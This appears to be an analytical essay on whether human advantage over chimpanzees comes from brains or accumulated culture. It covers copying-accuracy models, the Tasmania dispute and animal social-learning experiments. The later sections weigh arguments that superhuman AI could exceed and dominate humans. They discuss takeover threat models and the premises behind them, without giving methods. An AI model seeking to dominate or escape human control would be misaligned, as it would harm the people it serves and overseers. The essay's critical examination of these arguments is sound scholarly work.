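Culture has to improve what people know, and it can do this by giving them a better starting point. Someone with a reasonably good bow can try small changes to it, and about half will help. Someone who has never seen a bow has little chance of designing a good one. People can also copy whoever is most successful without knowing which of that person's habits matter.

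In 1824 a respected Greenlandic hunter, Jens Reimer, tried to steady his kayak for shooting by fixing a half-submerged board to the stern, modeled on a ship's rudder. The board was noisy and tended to come off. Younger hunters copied it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude boards below the waterline. The hidden boards worked, and over the next 50 years hunters refined them into the modern kayak keel, which nobody had planned.

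Small differences in how much each generation passes on can have large effects on how much a group accumulates. Suppose a group invents one useful technique per generation and passes on 90% of those it has. Its stock levels off at ten techniques, because it then loses techniques as fast as it invents them. If it passes on 99%, the stock levels off at 100. Doubling the rate of invention would only double the stock. In more detailed simulations, Lewis and Laland (2012) similarly found that accurate transmission mattered more than inventiveness.

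### Group size and copying accuracy

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how the number of learners affects skill. Each of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so a few turn out better than the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

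−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed distribution of copying errors. Larger groups do better because the best of many copies is likely to be better than the best of a few. Variation helps for the same reason. If everyone made the same mistake, there would be no better copy for the next generation to choose.

Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can maintain the skill, *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). The table shows two hypothetical skills, both with β = 1.

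| Skill | α | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners | Smallest group that can maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to copy | 5 | +3.9 | +2.5 | about 83 |
| Hard to copy | 8 | +0.9 | −0.5 | about 1,670 |

A group that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000 keeps improving at the easy skill but gradually loses the hard one. If its members became better at copying, so that α for the hard skill fell from 8 to 7, about 620 learners could maintain it.

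If techniques become harder to copy as they improve, the formula also limits progress. Improvement stops when α reaches β(0.577 + ln *N*), which with β = 1 is 7.5 for a thousand learners and 14.4 for a million. A population a thousand times as large can therefore maintain techniques only about twice as hard to copy by this measure. A small improvement in copying accuracy could help a species as much as an enormous increase in population.

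### Explorers and the Polar Inuit

Boyd and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two ships and three years' food to look for a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and the men eventually set out on foot. Boyd writes in *Culture* that 129 men died and that Inuit have raised children in the region for at least 700 years.

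Inuit hunters found a seal's breathing hole, felt the shape of the space below with a curved piece of antler, and laid a wisp of down over the opening so that it would move when the seal arrived. They needed harpoons with detachable heads, and layered caribou-skin clothing warm enough to stand still in for hours in the cold. The British had perhaps two years to work this out but did not. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived.

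The comparison is not quite fair, because Amundsen's party had only seven members. Hunting might not have fed more than a hundred extra people on King William Island, even if Franklin's men had known how to hunt there. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had also weakened them. Their deaths still show that adults with ordinary human brains could not quickly reinvent the local techniques.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case, because they were already used to living in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions. Visitors in the 1850s and 1860s found that the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and that its snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep in heat. People remembered that kayaks and bows had existed but could not make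 them. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced these tools, which the Polar Inuit adopted at once. Their population, which had been falling, began to grow again. The quick adoption suggests that they had lacked the knowledge to make the tools rather than a use for them.

### Copying by children and chimpanzees

If culture depends on faithful copying, children should copy more exactly than apes do. In 2005 Horner and Whiten tested this with a box containing a reward. A demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing useful, and then used it in a second hole to get the reward. When the box was opaque, young chimpanzees tended to copy both actions. When the box was transparent and the chimpanzees could see that the first action was useless, they mostly skipped it. Three- and four-year-old children copied both actions with either box.

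Boyd and colleagues report similar copying by children in Western and small-scale societies. This copying makes children less efficient than chimpanzees in the experiment, but it is a good habit when a technique has steps whose purpose nobody can see. Children may also copy because they want to please the adult or think they are learning the rules of a game. Either motive would help preserve a technique without requiring a better understanding of it.

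Children also help one another learn. In Dean and colleagues' 2012 experiment with the three-stage puzzle box, children often told or showed each other what to do and shared the stickers they won. The chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of this. Children who received more help got further with the puzzle, so part of the human advantage in learning from others may come from having willing teachers.

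People can follow useful customs without understanding them. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces the risk of fish poisoning. Boyd and colleagues report that the women share these taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

In 2019 Derex and colleagues created such a process in the laboratory. Students adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each student saw the previous student's last two designs. After five students the wheels were considerably faster, but the students understood no better what made them fast. This supports Boyd and colleagues against the view that improvement depends on insight. However, the wheel had only four weights to move, so trial and error could improve it considerably. Osiurak and Reynaud argued in 2020 that reasoning about how objects work is essential to human technology,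 and blind adjustment alone seems unlikely to have produced a steam engine.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich devised his model to explain why Tasmania's Aboriginal people had so few kinds of tools when Europeans arrived. People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when it was still joined to Australia, and rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanians later had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal people across the strait on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

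Excavations suggest that the Tasmanians lost some of their techniques. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and 15 in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared at about the same time, although they may have come from seals' stomachs, in which case the Tasmanians might never have fished. Meanwhile, stone tools improved a little. Henrich argues that isolation reduced the number of people who could learn from each other, so the Tasmanians kept simple skills and lost difficult ones. He estimates that the island had about 4,000 people, of whom perhaps 800 to 1,000 could learn a given skill from one another.

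To answer the suggestion that the Tasmanians might have dropped techniques that were no longer worth the trouble, Henrich compares them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. The Fuegians lived in a similar but colder climate and used bone tools, nets, bows and sewn canoes, so a cold coast does not by itself make such things useless. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they had contact with peoples to the north.

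Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this explanation. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easily made by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. On this evidence, they did not lose the most difficult skills first, contrary to the model's prediction.

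Vaesen and colleagues also object that everyone in the model copies the best performer. In simulations where people copy only their parents, or the most common behaviour, a larger population does not produce greater skill. They then reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology in real societies. Only two found an effect of population size. Four found that tool complexity was related only to environmental risk, such as the danger of failing to find food.

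Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied later that year that people often learn from their parents first and then from someone more successful. If a fraction *p* of learning follows the best performer, the model multiplies the whole rate of change by *p*. This slows progress, but the smallest group that can maintain the skill stays the same size as long as *p* is above zero. They also point out that what matters is how many people share information, including people in neighbouring groups, so a census is the wrong measure.

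That second reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody can count how many people learned from one another in a prehistoric society. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem. In 2013 Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and larger groups were better at keeping the more complicated design. The mechanism can therefore work, at least over an hour or so. The critics have the stronger case on Tasmania, and Henrich and colleagues left their answer on that evidence to a separate paper. The Polar Inuit are a clearer example of a small group losing valuable techniques, although they lost them suddenly in an epidemic, rather than through the slow decline the model describes.

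### A modern brain long before farming

The simplest argument for the culture account comes from the archaeological record. *Homo sapiens* is at least 230,000 years old. Farming began about 11,500 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago and modern science about 400 years ago. Our species therefore spent 95% of its existence without farming and nearly 98% without writing. Brain growth did not cause these recent changes, since the brain became slightly smaller during the same period.

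New mutations that improved thinking are also an unlikely cause. People reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, and their descendants had little contact with the rest of the world until recent centuries. Aboriginal Australians did not invent writing, yet their children learn to read and do mathematics as other children do. The simplest explanation is that the ancestors of all living people already had the ability to learn these skills. Societies in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas also took up farming independently, all within a few thousand years of one another. It is very unlikely that each had just acquired a suitable mutation.

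Genes may still have contributed a lot to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees lived through the same 11,500 years and did not start to farm. An inherited ability can be necessary for an achievement that comes 100,000 years later, just as people could have learned to drive long before anyone built a car.

The brain may also have kept changing after 230,000 years ago. In 2018 Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz compared fossil braincases and found that the earliest *Homo sapiens* had large but elongated brains. The rounder modern shape developed gradually, reaching the range seen in living people between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the new shape improved thinking, but a late genetic change remains possible. Stone tools are also a poor guide to how people thought, because songs, stories, knowledge of the land and most objects made of wood or skin leave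 almost no trace.

The long delay before farming is a puzzle for the culture account too, if earlier people could think and copy as well as we do. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate before about 11,500 years ago was too cold, dry and changeable for farming. Compounding may also have contributed to the delay. If each technique makes others easier to invent, the total can grow by a steady percentage, and half of all techniques then appear in the most recent doubling. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, add that political, legal and scientific institutions, themselves products of culture, help groups reach better decisions.

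Small populations are a third possible explanation. In 2009 Powell, Shennan and Thomas proposed that art and more complex tools appeared in each region once enough people lived there. Vaesen and colleagues reply that, according to newer genetic estimates, Africa's population was shrinking when such objects appeared there, and Europe's was at a historic low when they appeared in Europe. Population size is therefore the least secure of these explanations.

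### What chimpanzees and bumblebees learned in 2024

Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there were no convincing examples of cumulative culture in other animals, and that these animals' traditions consist of things individuals can learn on their own. Two experiments published in 2024 challenged the second claim.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of them managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group and returned it to the others. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned the technique, and the order in which they learned it was consistent with who had watched whom.

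Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab aside and then pushing a red one. The first step earned no reward. Bees without a demonstrator failed to open the box, even when they had up to 24 days. The researchers could train the demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. Yet a third of the bees that spent time with a trained demonstrator learned both steps without that reward. A bumblebee has only about a million neurons, so an animal does not need a large brain to learn something from others that it has not discovered alone.

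Neither experiment clearly shows cumulative culture. In 2018 Mesoudi and Thornton proposed four minimum requirements for it: an animal changes its behaviour, others learn the change from it, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements build on one another. The chimpanzees and bees learned from others, but humans had invented the solutions, and no animal went on to improve them. Failure over three months or 24 days also does not prove that no chimpanzee or bee could ever find the solution.

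Other evidence comes closer to showing cumulative culture in animals. In 2017 Sasaki and Biro flew homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. The routes became more direct over these "generations". In 2024 Gunasekaram and colleagues compared wild chimpanzee populations, using genetic signs of past migration. Populations that had exchanged members were more likely to share the most complex sets of tools, as we would expect if chimpanzees rarely invent such techniques and the techniques spread through contact between populations.

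Morgan and Feldman argued in the same year that many animals have cumulative culture, but that only human culture is open-ended. Pigeons can improve a route only until it is nearly straight, while humans keep finding new things to make. If they are right, humans differ from other animals in how far their culture can accumulate, which again raises the question of what lets human learners handle longer and more complicated techniques.

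### Apes in human homes and gene–culture coevolution

The main objection to the culture account is that exposing an ape to human culture does not give it human intelligence. If apes lacked only knowledge, one raised by people should acquire a good deal of it. Kanzi, a bonobo, spent years among people who used symbols and spoken English with him, but when researchers compared his language with a child's, he was still far behind.

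Upbringing can considerably improve an ape's ability to imitate, but the improvement levels off early. In 1993 Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Kruger compared chimpanzees raised by their mothers, apes raised among people, and children aged 18 and 30 months. The mother-raised chimpanzees imitated poorly, while the human-raised apes copied new actions on objects about as well as the children.

Boyd and colleagues accept that chimpanzees cannot be raised to become human, but reply that genes and culture shaped each other (*gene–culture coevolution*). Once a group had useful knowledge to pass on, children who learned it quickly were more likely to survive. Natural selection then favoured larger brains, more attention to skilled adults and a longer childhood. Better learners could in turn sustain more knowledge. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, Richerson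 and Boyd (2020) attribute our long childhood to this dependence on culture.

Culture has clearly changed human genes in some cases. After people began to keep cattle, gene variants that let adults digest milk spread in several herding populations. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich also attributes our small stomachs and short colons to cooking, which partly breaks down food before we eat it. The claim that culture enlarged the brain is harder to test because brains could have grown for other reasons.

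The evidence is mixed on whether culture came before brain growth. Stone toolmaking began before brains grew much, but early tools may not have required accumulated culture. In 2024, Paige and Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. Until about 1.8 million years ago, the tools needed no more steps than those that apes and untrained people make in experiments. Complexity rose sharply only around 600,000 years ago, when human relatives already had brains more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. Accumulated culture may therefore explain the later growth of the brain better than the earlier growth, unless the earlier knowledge was about things such as plants and hunting, which stone tools would not reveal.

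The account must also explain how this process started. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so it is an advantage only if there is plenty to learn, but that much knowledge can build up only among animals that already learn well. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich suggests that living on the ground helped our ancestors overcome this problem. It freed their hands for tools, and predators forced them into larger groups, where they saw more of what others did. He acknowledges that this is speculative.

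If coevolution happened as Boyd and colleagues describe, the culture account competes less directly with the size account than it seems to. Culture would explain why the brain grew, and the larger brain would explain why a human child can learn what a chimpanzee cannot. Cantlon and Piantadosi regard their theory as compatible with versions of the culture account that include growth in general learning and memory, but they object that such versions do not explain how better general learning leads to new kinds of ability. An architecture account could also fit, if natural selection favoured a better learning rule.

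### Why inventing and absorbing are hard to separate

A society's level of technology doesn't show whether humans are mainly better at inventing things or at absorbing what others have invented. In the earlier example, a group that invents one technique per generation and keeps 99% of its existing techniques ends up with 100, and so does a group that invents ten and keeps 90%.

A test of individual invention partly measures what people have learned from others, because they solve new puzzles using words, numbers and tricks they have picked up. The same problem applies to tests of AI systems trained on human writing. Learning from others also takes some invention. Someone watching an expert make a bow sees the movements but not the reasons for them, and has to work out which details matter. Henrich's α combines the two abilities, because copies improve both when people watch more carefully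 and when they can work out a missing step.

The best experiments compare animals' performance on a problem with and without a demonstrator, as the 2024 studies did. A fair comparison with humans would need a problem equally new to them, and even then they would bring a lifetime of culture to it. If a chimpanzee fails alone but succeeds after watching a demonstrator, it can learn the solution from others. A child who succeeds alone may have invented the solution, or may have learned how such things work years earlier from other people's toys and tools.

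## Whether AI could exceed humans as humans exceed chimpanzees

The human–chimpanzee analogy is the argument that advanced AI may come to exceed humans as humans exceed chimpanzees. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. When a critic complained that people who expect superhuman AI treat intelligence as a kind of superpower, Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this was "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee".

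The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that our fate could depend on machines as gorillas' fate now depends on us. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone if developers built it on the current path. In the book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they describe the human brain as a larger and slightly improved version of the chimpanzee's, and add, "If it can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AIs too."

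These arguments rest on four premises:

1. Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees.
2. The cause lies in individual brains.
3. Machines can improve on human brains in the same respect, by a comparable margin.
4. A comparable margin has comparable effects.

The first premise is plainly true of accumulated achievement. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees none. But a Nobel Prize also depends on laboratories, textbooks and several centuries of earlier chemistry, so prizes are poor evidence for the second premise, which concerns individual brains.

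The third premise requires a way to measure the margin. One possible measure is size. The human brain has 3.3 times the volume of a chimpanzee's. The supplement gives OpenAI's GPT-2 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which came out four years later. That is a 1,200-fold increase, equivalent to almost six enlargements of 3.3 times each. If each enlargement had opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans, GPT-4 would have been almost six such gaps ahead of GPT-2. So either size is the wrong measure or most enlargements have much smaller effects. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know whether another three- or fourfold enlargement would be enough, or whether AI needs a new architecture and a decade of research.

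People draw at least four conclusions from the analogy, and some need much more support than others.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Minds above ours are possible | Only that machines can improve on human brains by some margin |
| The gap could be large | Premise 3 in full, and premises 1 and 2 if the chimpanzee gap is the evidence |
| Such minds would be incomprehensible to us | All four premises, and that chimpanzees fail to understand us because we are so far ahead of them, not because they lack abstract thought |
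| They would dominate us | All four premises, and that the machines have goals that conflict with ours and the means to pursue them |

### Whether intelligence can go higher

In 2017, Yudkowsky answered a critic, François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras. Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist, so machines cannot have more of it than humans. He says that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human is good at being human. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

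Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains patterns, so it is not a random draw from all possible problems. Suppose a coin has come up heads *M* times and tails *N* times. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) on the next throw. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a probability of 73%.

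But Laplace's rule uses only the total numbers of heads and tails. After HTTHTTHTTHTT it gives heads a 36% chance, while a person notices the repetition and is nearly sure that heads comes next. A person is therefore more general than Laplace's rule. A machine that could find any pattern with a short description would be more general still, although no real computer could run the ideal version. This is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem because it shows that minds can be more or less general in a world like ours, but it doesn't show how far a practical machine could exceed humans.

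In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues for a different limit. He thinks natural selection stopped favouring greater intelligence once language let people cooperate in large groups, so no species anywhere will evolve to be smarter than humans. Even if he is right about evolution, engineers can build things that natural selection cannot. Yudkowsky's example is wheels, which no animal has in place of legs. Chess programs also surpass every human at a task that requires a lot of thought. The first conclusion is therefore secure without the comparison to chimpanzees.

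### What differences among people show

Chollet also argues that if the brain determined how much someone could achieve, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world. They do not, so he concludes that a superhuman brain would not bring much power either.

Yudkowsky answers that people differ too little for comparisons among them to show much about how far AI could exceed humans. Albert Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's, or 10,000 times as fast. Nor could Einstein have inherited a complex new mental mechanism that others lacked. Suppose such a mechanism needs ten genes and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 will have all ten, and that person's children will usually lose the combination. Natural selection can therefore build complex machinery only when nearly everyone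 already has most of the parts. This limit on human variation does not restrict what other designs could do, just as we could learn little about the best human by studying the best chimpanzee.

Others use the same differences among people to argue that AI could improve very quickly. People have almost the same genes and brains of similar size, yet some make mathematical discoveries that most people could not. They conclude that small changes to a brain can bring large gains. But training and opportunity account for some of the difference, and a large gain from one small change does not mean that further changes would add as much. Differences among people therefore do not show whether a gap between humans and machines would be large or small.

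### Civilisation or the single brain

Chollet's most important objection is to the second premise. He argues that most of a person's intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools, and that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". In his view, civilisation as a whole may produce superhuman AI, but no single mind, human or artificial, can design a mind greater than itself.

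In a debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson argued that growth comes from many innovations that spread through an economy, so one AI project would be unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. The forum essay *Limits to Learning* argues that data limits intelligence, whatever kind of brain or machine processes the data. On that view, studying slices of Einstein's brain would not explain why he was so smart.

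Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and this did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. This fairly answers the claim that any mind's surroundings hold it near the human level, but it does not show that brains alone caused the gap. A defender of the culture account could say that humans got ahead by changing their surroundings.

Chollet takes children who grow up without human contact and never fully acquire language as evidence that intelligence comes from culture. Yudkowsky compares them to the human visual cortex, which does not develop well without visual input. The cortex needs that input because the input was always present while the cortex evolved, not because the input contains all the instructions for seeing. Human children have likewise always had other people around them. A brain could therefore need culture and still inherit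 much of its ability, which also fits the evidence from apes that grew up in human homes and did not become human.

Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Human players learn from teachers and from records of earlier games, and even the most talented could not reinvent all that knowledge alone. The first AlphaGo also began with records of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human.

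AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in those three days. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. The program didn't need human civilisation's experience of Go because it quickly gained a vast amount of its own. This was possible because a program can apply the rules of Go to determine who has won immediately and with very little computation, whereas a new theory in medicine may need years of trials on patients. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that no single system can surpass what a civilisation has learned, but it is weaker evidence about subjects in which a machine can't generate its own reliable data.

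Yudkowsky's other example is a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, defeated thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information between them. But the crowd chose its moves by vote, which is a poor way to use its best members, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Although the game shows that one expert can beat a badly organised crowd, Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, and no single expert could replace a civilisation.

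If civilisation is the main cause of the human advantage, the third premise has to be about groups of machines. This may make a large gap more likely, because machines can share knowledge in ways that people can't. A commenter on the forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train and then dies. An AI system, by contrast, might be able to copy itself within minutes. In the earlier example, a group that invented one technique per generation and kept 99% of its techniques levelled off at 100, but a group that lost none would keep accumulating them.

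A copy of an AI has everything the original knew, but two copies that later learn different things cannot simply combine their knowledge. They can exchange text or train on each other's records, which is closer to how people share knowledge, though much faster. Copies also have the same blind spots, so they may all make the same mistake.

Machines have also relied on human culture to get started. Another commenter on the same essay asks what a developer in 1950 could have done with the computing power and code for a modern language model but no internet to train it on. The developer probably could not have done much. Chollet and Hanson are therefore right that the chimpanzee gap does not measure what one better brain can do alone. But their objection does not refute the second conclusion, because a society of machines could start with everything humans have written and add to it.

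### One scale of intelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a drawing, based on one by Yudkowsky, that places all minds on one line. The village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, with chimpanzees and mice below them and a lot of room above. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, quotes a version with numbers, in which rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average human 98 and Einstein 100. On that scale, a future AI might score several hundred. On this picture, an AI that had reached the level of the village idiot would need to improve only a little more to pass Einstein.

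Vinding tests the idea on chess, where the Elo system rates players by their results. If two players' ratings differ by *d*, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half. The highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect chess machine would be rated around 3,600.

| Players | Difference in rating | Weaker player's expected score |
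|---|---|---|
| Carlsen and a beginner (300) | 2,582 | about 1 in 2.9 million |
| Carlsen and an expert (2,000) | 882 | 0.6% |
| Perfect machine and Carlsen | 718 | 1.6% |

The human range is thus more than three times as wide as the space above it, the reverse of what Bostrom's drawing suggests. Vinding adds that computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice in the 1950s to beating Kasparov in 1997, while their computing power grew a million-fold.

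The top end of this comparison is unreliable because human ratings are based on games against other humans, while chess engines' ratings are mostly based on games against other engines. Only rating differences within each pool are meaningful, since adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. In 2025 Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, was rated about 3,650 on one widely used list, which is above the supposed maximum and 768 points above Carlsen's best rating. If the two lists were out of line by 300 points in either direction, the real difference would be 468 or 1,068 points, and Carlsen's expected score would be 6% or 0.2%.

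Chess results may also understate how much very strong players differ in understanding. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who makes no serious mistake. Scientific research has no such built-in limit.

Much of the distance between a beginner and Carlsen also comes from practice, because Carlsen has studied chess since childhood with books, coaches and computers. Bostrom's drawing is about how capable minds are, so a fairer test would compare people with equal training. The 40 years between novice and champion are not a stable measure either, because AlphaGo Zero crossed the whole human range in Go in three days.

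Chess still shows that people can differ enormously at a mental task, and that we cannot assume a machine will move quickly from the level of the worst human to that of the best. But a program that beats Carlsen may be unable to do anything else, which makes it hard to rank intelligence on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating intelligence as one linear quantity. On this view, even a very capable AI will sometimes fail at tasks that look easy, and a high score on an IQ test does not guarantee ability elsewhere. Such a system could be far above humans in some respects and below them in others, so no single position on Bostrom's line could represent it.

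### A step that happens only once

Vinding's main objection is to the fourth premise. He argues that humans differ from chimpanzees by two steps from nothing to something, and that these steps can't be repeated. One is symbolic language, which lets people describe the world and build theories about it. The other is technology that improves over generations. For example, chimpanzees get energy only by eating, while humans use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. An AI could harvest more energy than we do, but it would be expanding something humans already do.

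He makes the same argument about science. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a smarter mind could improve these predictions only slightly. Biologists have discovered evolution by natural selection, and later refinements are unlikely to matter as much.

Yudkowsky and Soares nearly concede part of this. They explain the human advantage partly by thresholds, which they compare to the one in a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in the material makes an enormous difference to the result. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, a thousand neutrons will have almost no descendants after a thousand rounds. If each leads to 1.01, the thousand will become about 21 million. Human ancestors may have crossed a similar threshold when they became able to keep and improve what they knew. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language and science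 may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. They think AI may have other thresholds, such as better long-term memory or the ability to build smarter AI, but do not claim to know where these lie.

Vinding is right that the ratio between human and chimpanzee technology cannot be repeated, since nothing can be infinitely far ahead of a civilisation that already has technology. But whether a change counts as a first step depends on how we describe it. Antibiotics, for example, can be described as one more medicine or as the first reliable cure for many infections. Success in one field also doesn't mean that others have little left to discover, since doctors still cannot stop people from ageing even though astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead.

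A difference of degree can also have very large effects, as when an army with rifles fights an army with spears, though both have weapons technology. Vinding's argument is therefore a good reason not to expect the gap between chimpanzees and humans to recur in the same form, but it does not show that the next gap would be small or harmless.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind could exceed humans as humans exceed chimpanzees. He calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can understand. The idea comes from computer science, where a universal computer with enough time and memory can run any program that another computer can run. Deutsch says that if a human brain is too slow or has too little memory to grasp some part of reality, people can use computers, as they have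 long used pencil and paper.

Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, argues against the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish don't understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans already have sciences of minds, computers and animal behaviour. In the same essay, Vinding cites the writer Ramez Naam's example of a computer that uses all the energy of a star. People cannot build one but can calculate how much computing it could do and how long its signals would take to reach another star.

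Yudkowsky's counterexample is a person in 1517 who sees the plans for an air conditioner. That person would not recognise the machine as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. So people can fail to recognise a good plan even if they can think abstractly. But a bright person from 1517 could presumably learn the physics in a few months, and no chimpanzee could. The example shows that we might be unable to predict what a smarter mind would do, but it doesn't show that we could never understand it afterwards.

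Even if humans are universal in Deutsch's sense, speed, memory and error rates still limit what they can do. At one step per second, a person would take about 32,000 years to finish a calculation with a trillion steps. Someone who makes one mistake in every 10,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000 of completing 100,000 steps without a mistake. Computers remove these limits, but the person using one may understand only the answer. For example, computers have found chess endings in which one side can force checkmate in more than 500 moves. Anyone can check that each move is legal, but nobody can explain in ordinary chess terms why most of them are necessary.

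There is also no proof that humans are universal explainers. Universal computation requires only that a person can follow any set of instructions, which they can do without understanding what the instructions are for. But it is hard to name a useful task that humans could never do given unlimited time, whereas there are many that chimpanzees will never do. This counts against the third conclusion, at least in its strong form. It hardly affects the other three, because a rival that solves in a week what takes humanity a thousand years would be far ahead of us even if we could eventually follow its reasoning.

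### Chimpanzees and leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises an objection to the fourth conclusion. There seems to be no general rule that the smartest animal in a place controls it. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but chimpanzees do not dominate the leopards they live alongside, which are presumably less intelligent and sometimes kill them.

The essay therefore suggests that greater intelligence gives an animal control only when the animal crosses some qualitative divide, and leaves open whether another divide lies between humans and AI. Commenters propose several candidates for the divide humans crossed, including weapons, stored food and the ability to pass on knowledge. If one of these explains human dominance, the fourth premise is false as a general rule, because equal gains in intelligence can have very different effects.

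Farming began long after the modern human brain evolved, which also suggests that intelligence alone does not bring power. In *Better without AI*, which one commenter quotes, David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He overstates the case, since people had spread as far as Australia long before farming, while chimpanzees remained in Africa.

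Another commenter objects that most conflicts are unlike chess because both sides can lose. In the Hawk–Dove game, which biologists use to model fights between animals, two players compete for something worth *V*. Hawks fight and doves give way, so a hawk takes everything from a dove. Two doves share the prize, and two hawks each have an even chance of gaining *V* or losing *C* through injury. When *C* is greater than *V*, the share of hawks in the population settles at *V*/*C*. If *V* is 2 and *C* is 10, only 20% are hawks, because if there were more, hawks would do worse on average than doves.

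The game explains why stags often give way instead of fighting to the death, and why a smarter player need not win. A player who convinces an opponent that they will never back down may win without being clever. But the model assumes that the two animals fight equally well. If one side could win almost every fight with little risk to itself, it would no longer benefit from restraint. Humans with rifles are roughly in that position against chimpanzees. The analogy was supposed to establish whether AI would have such an advantage over humans.

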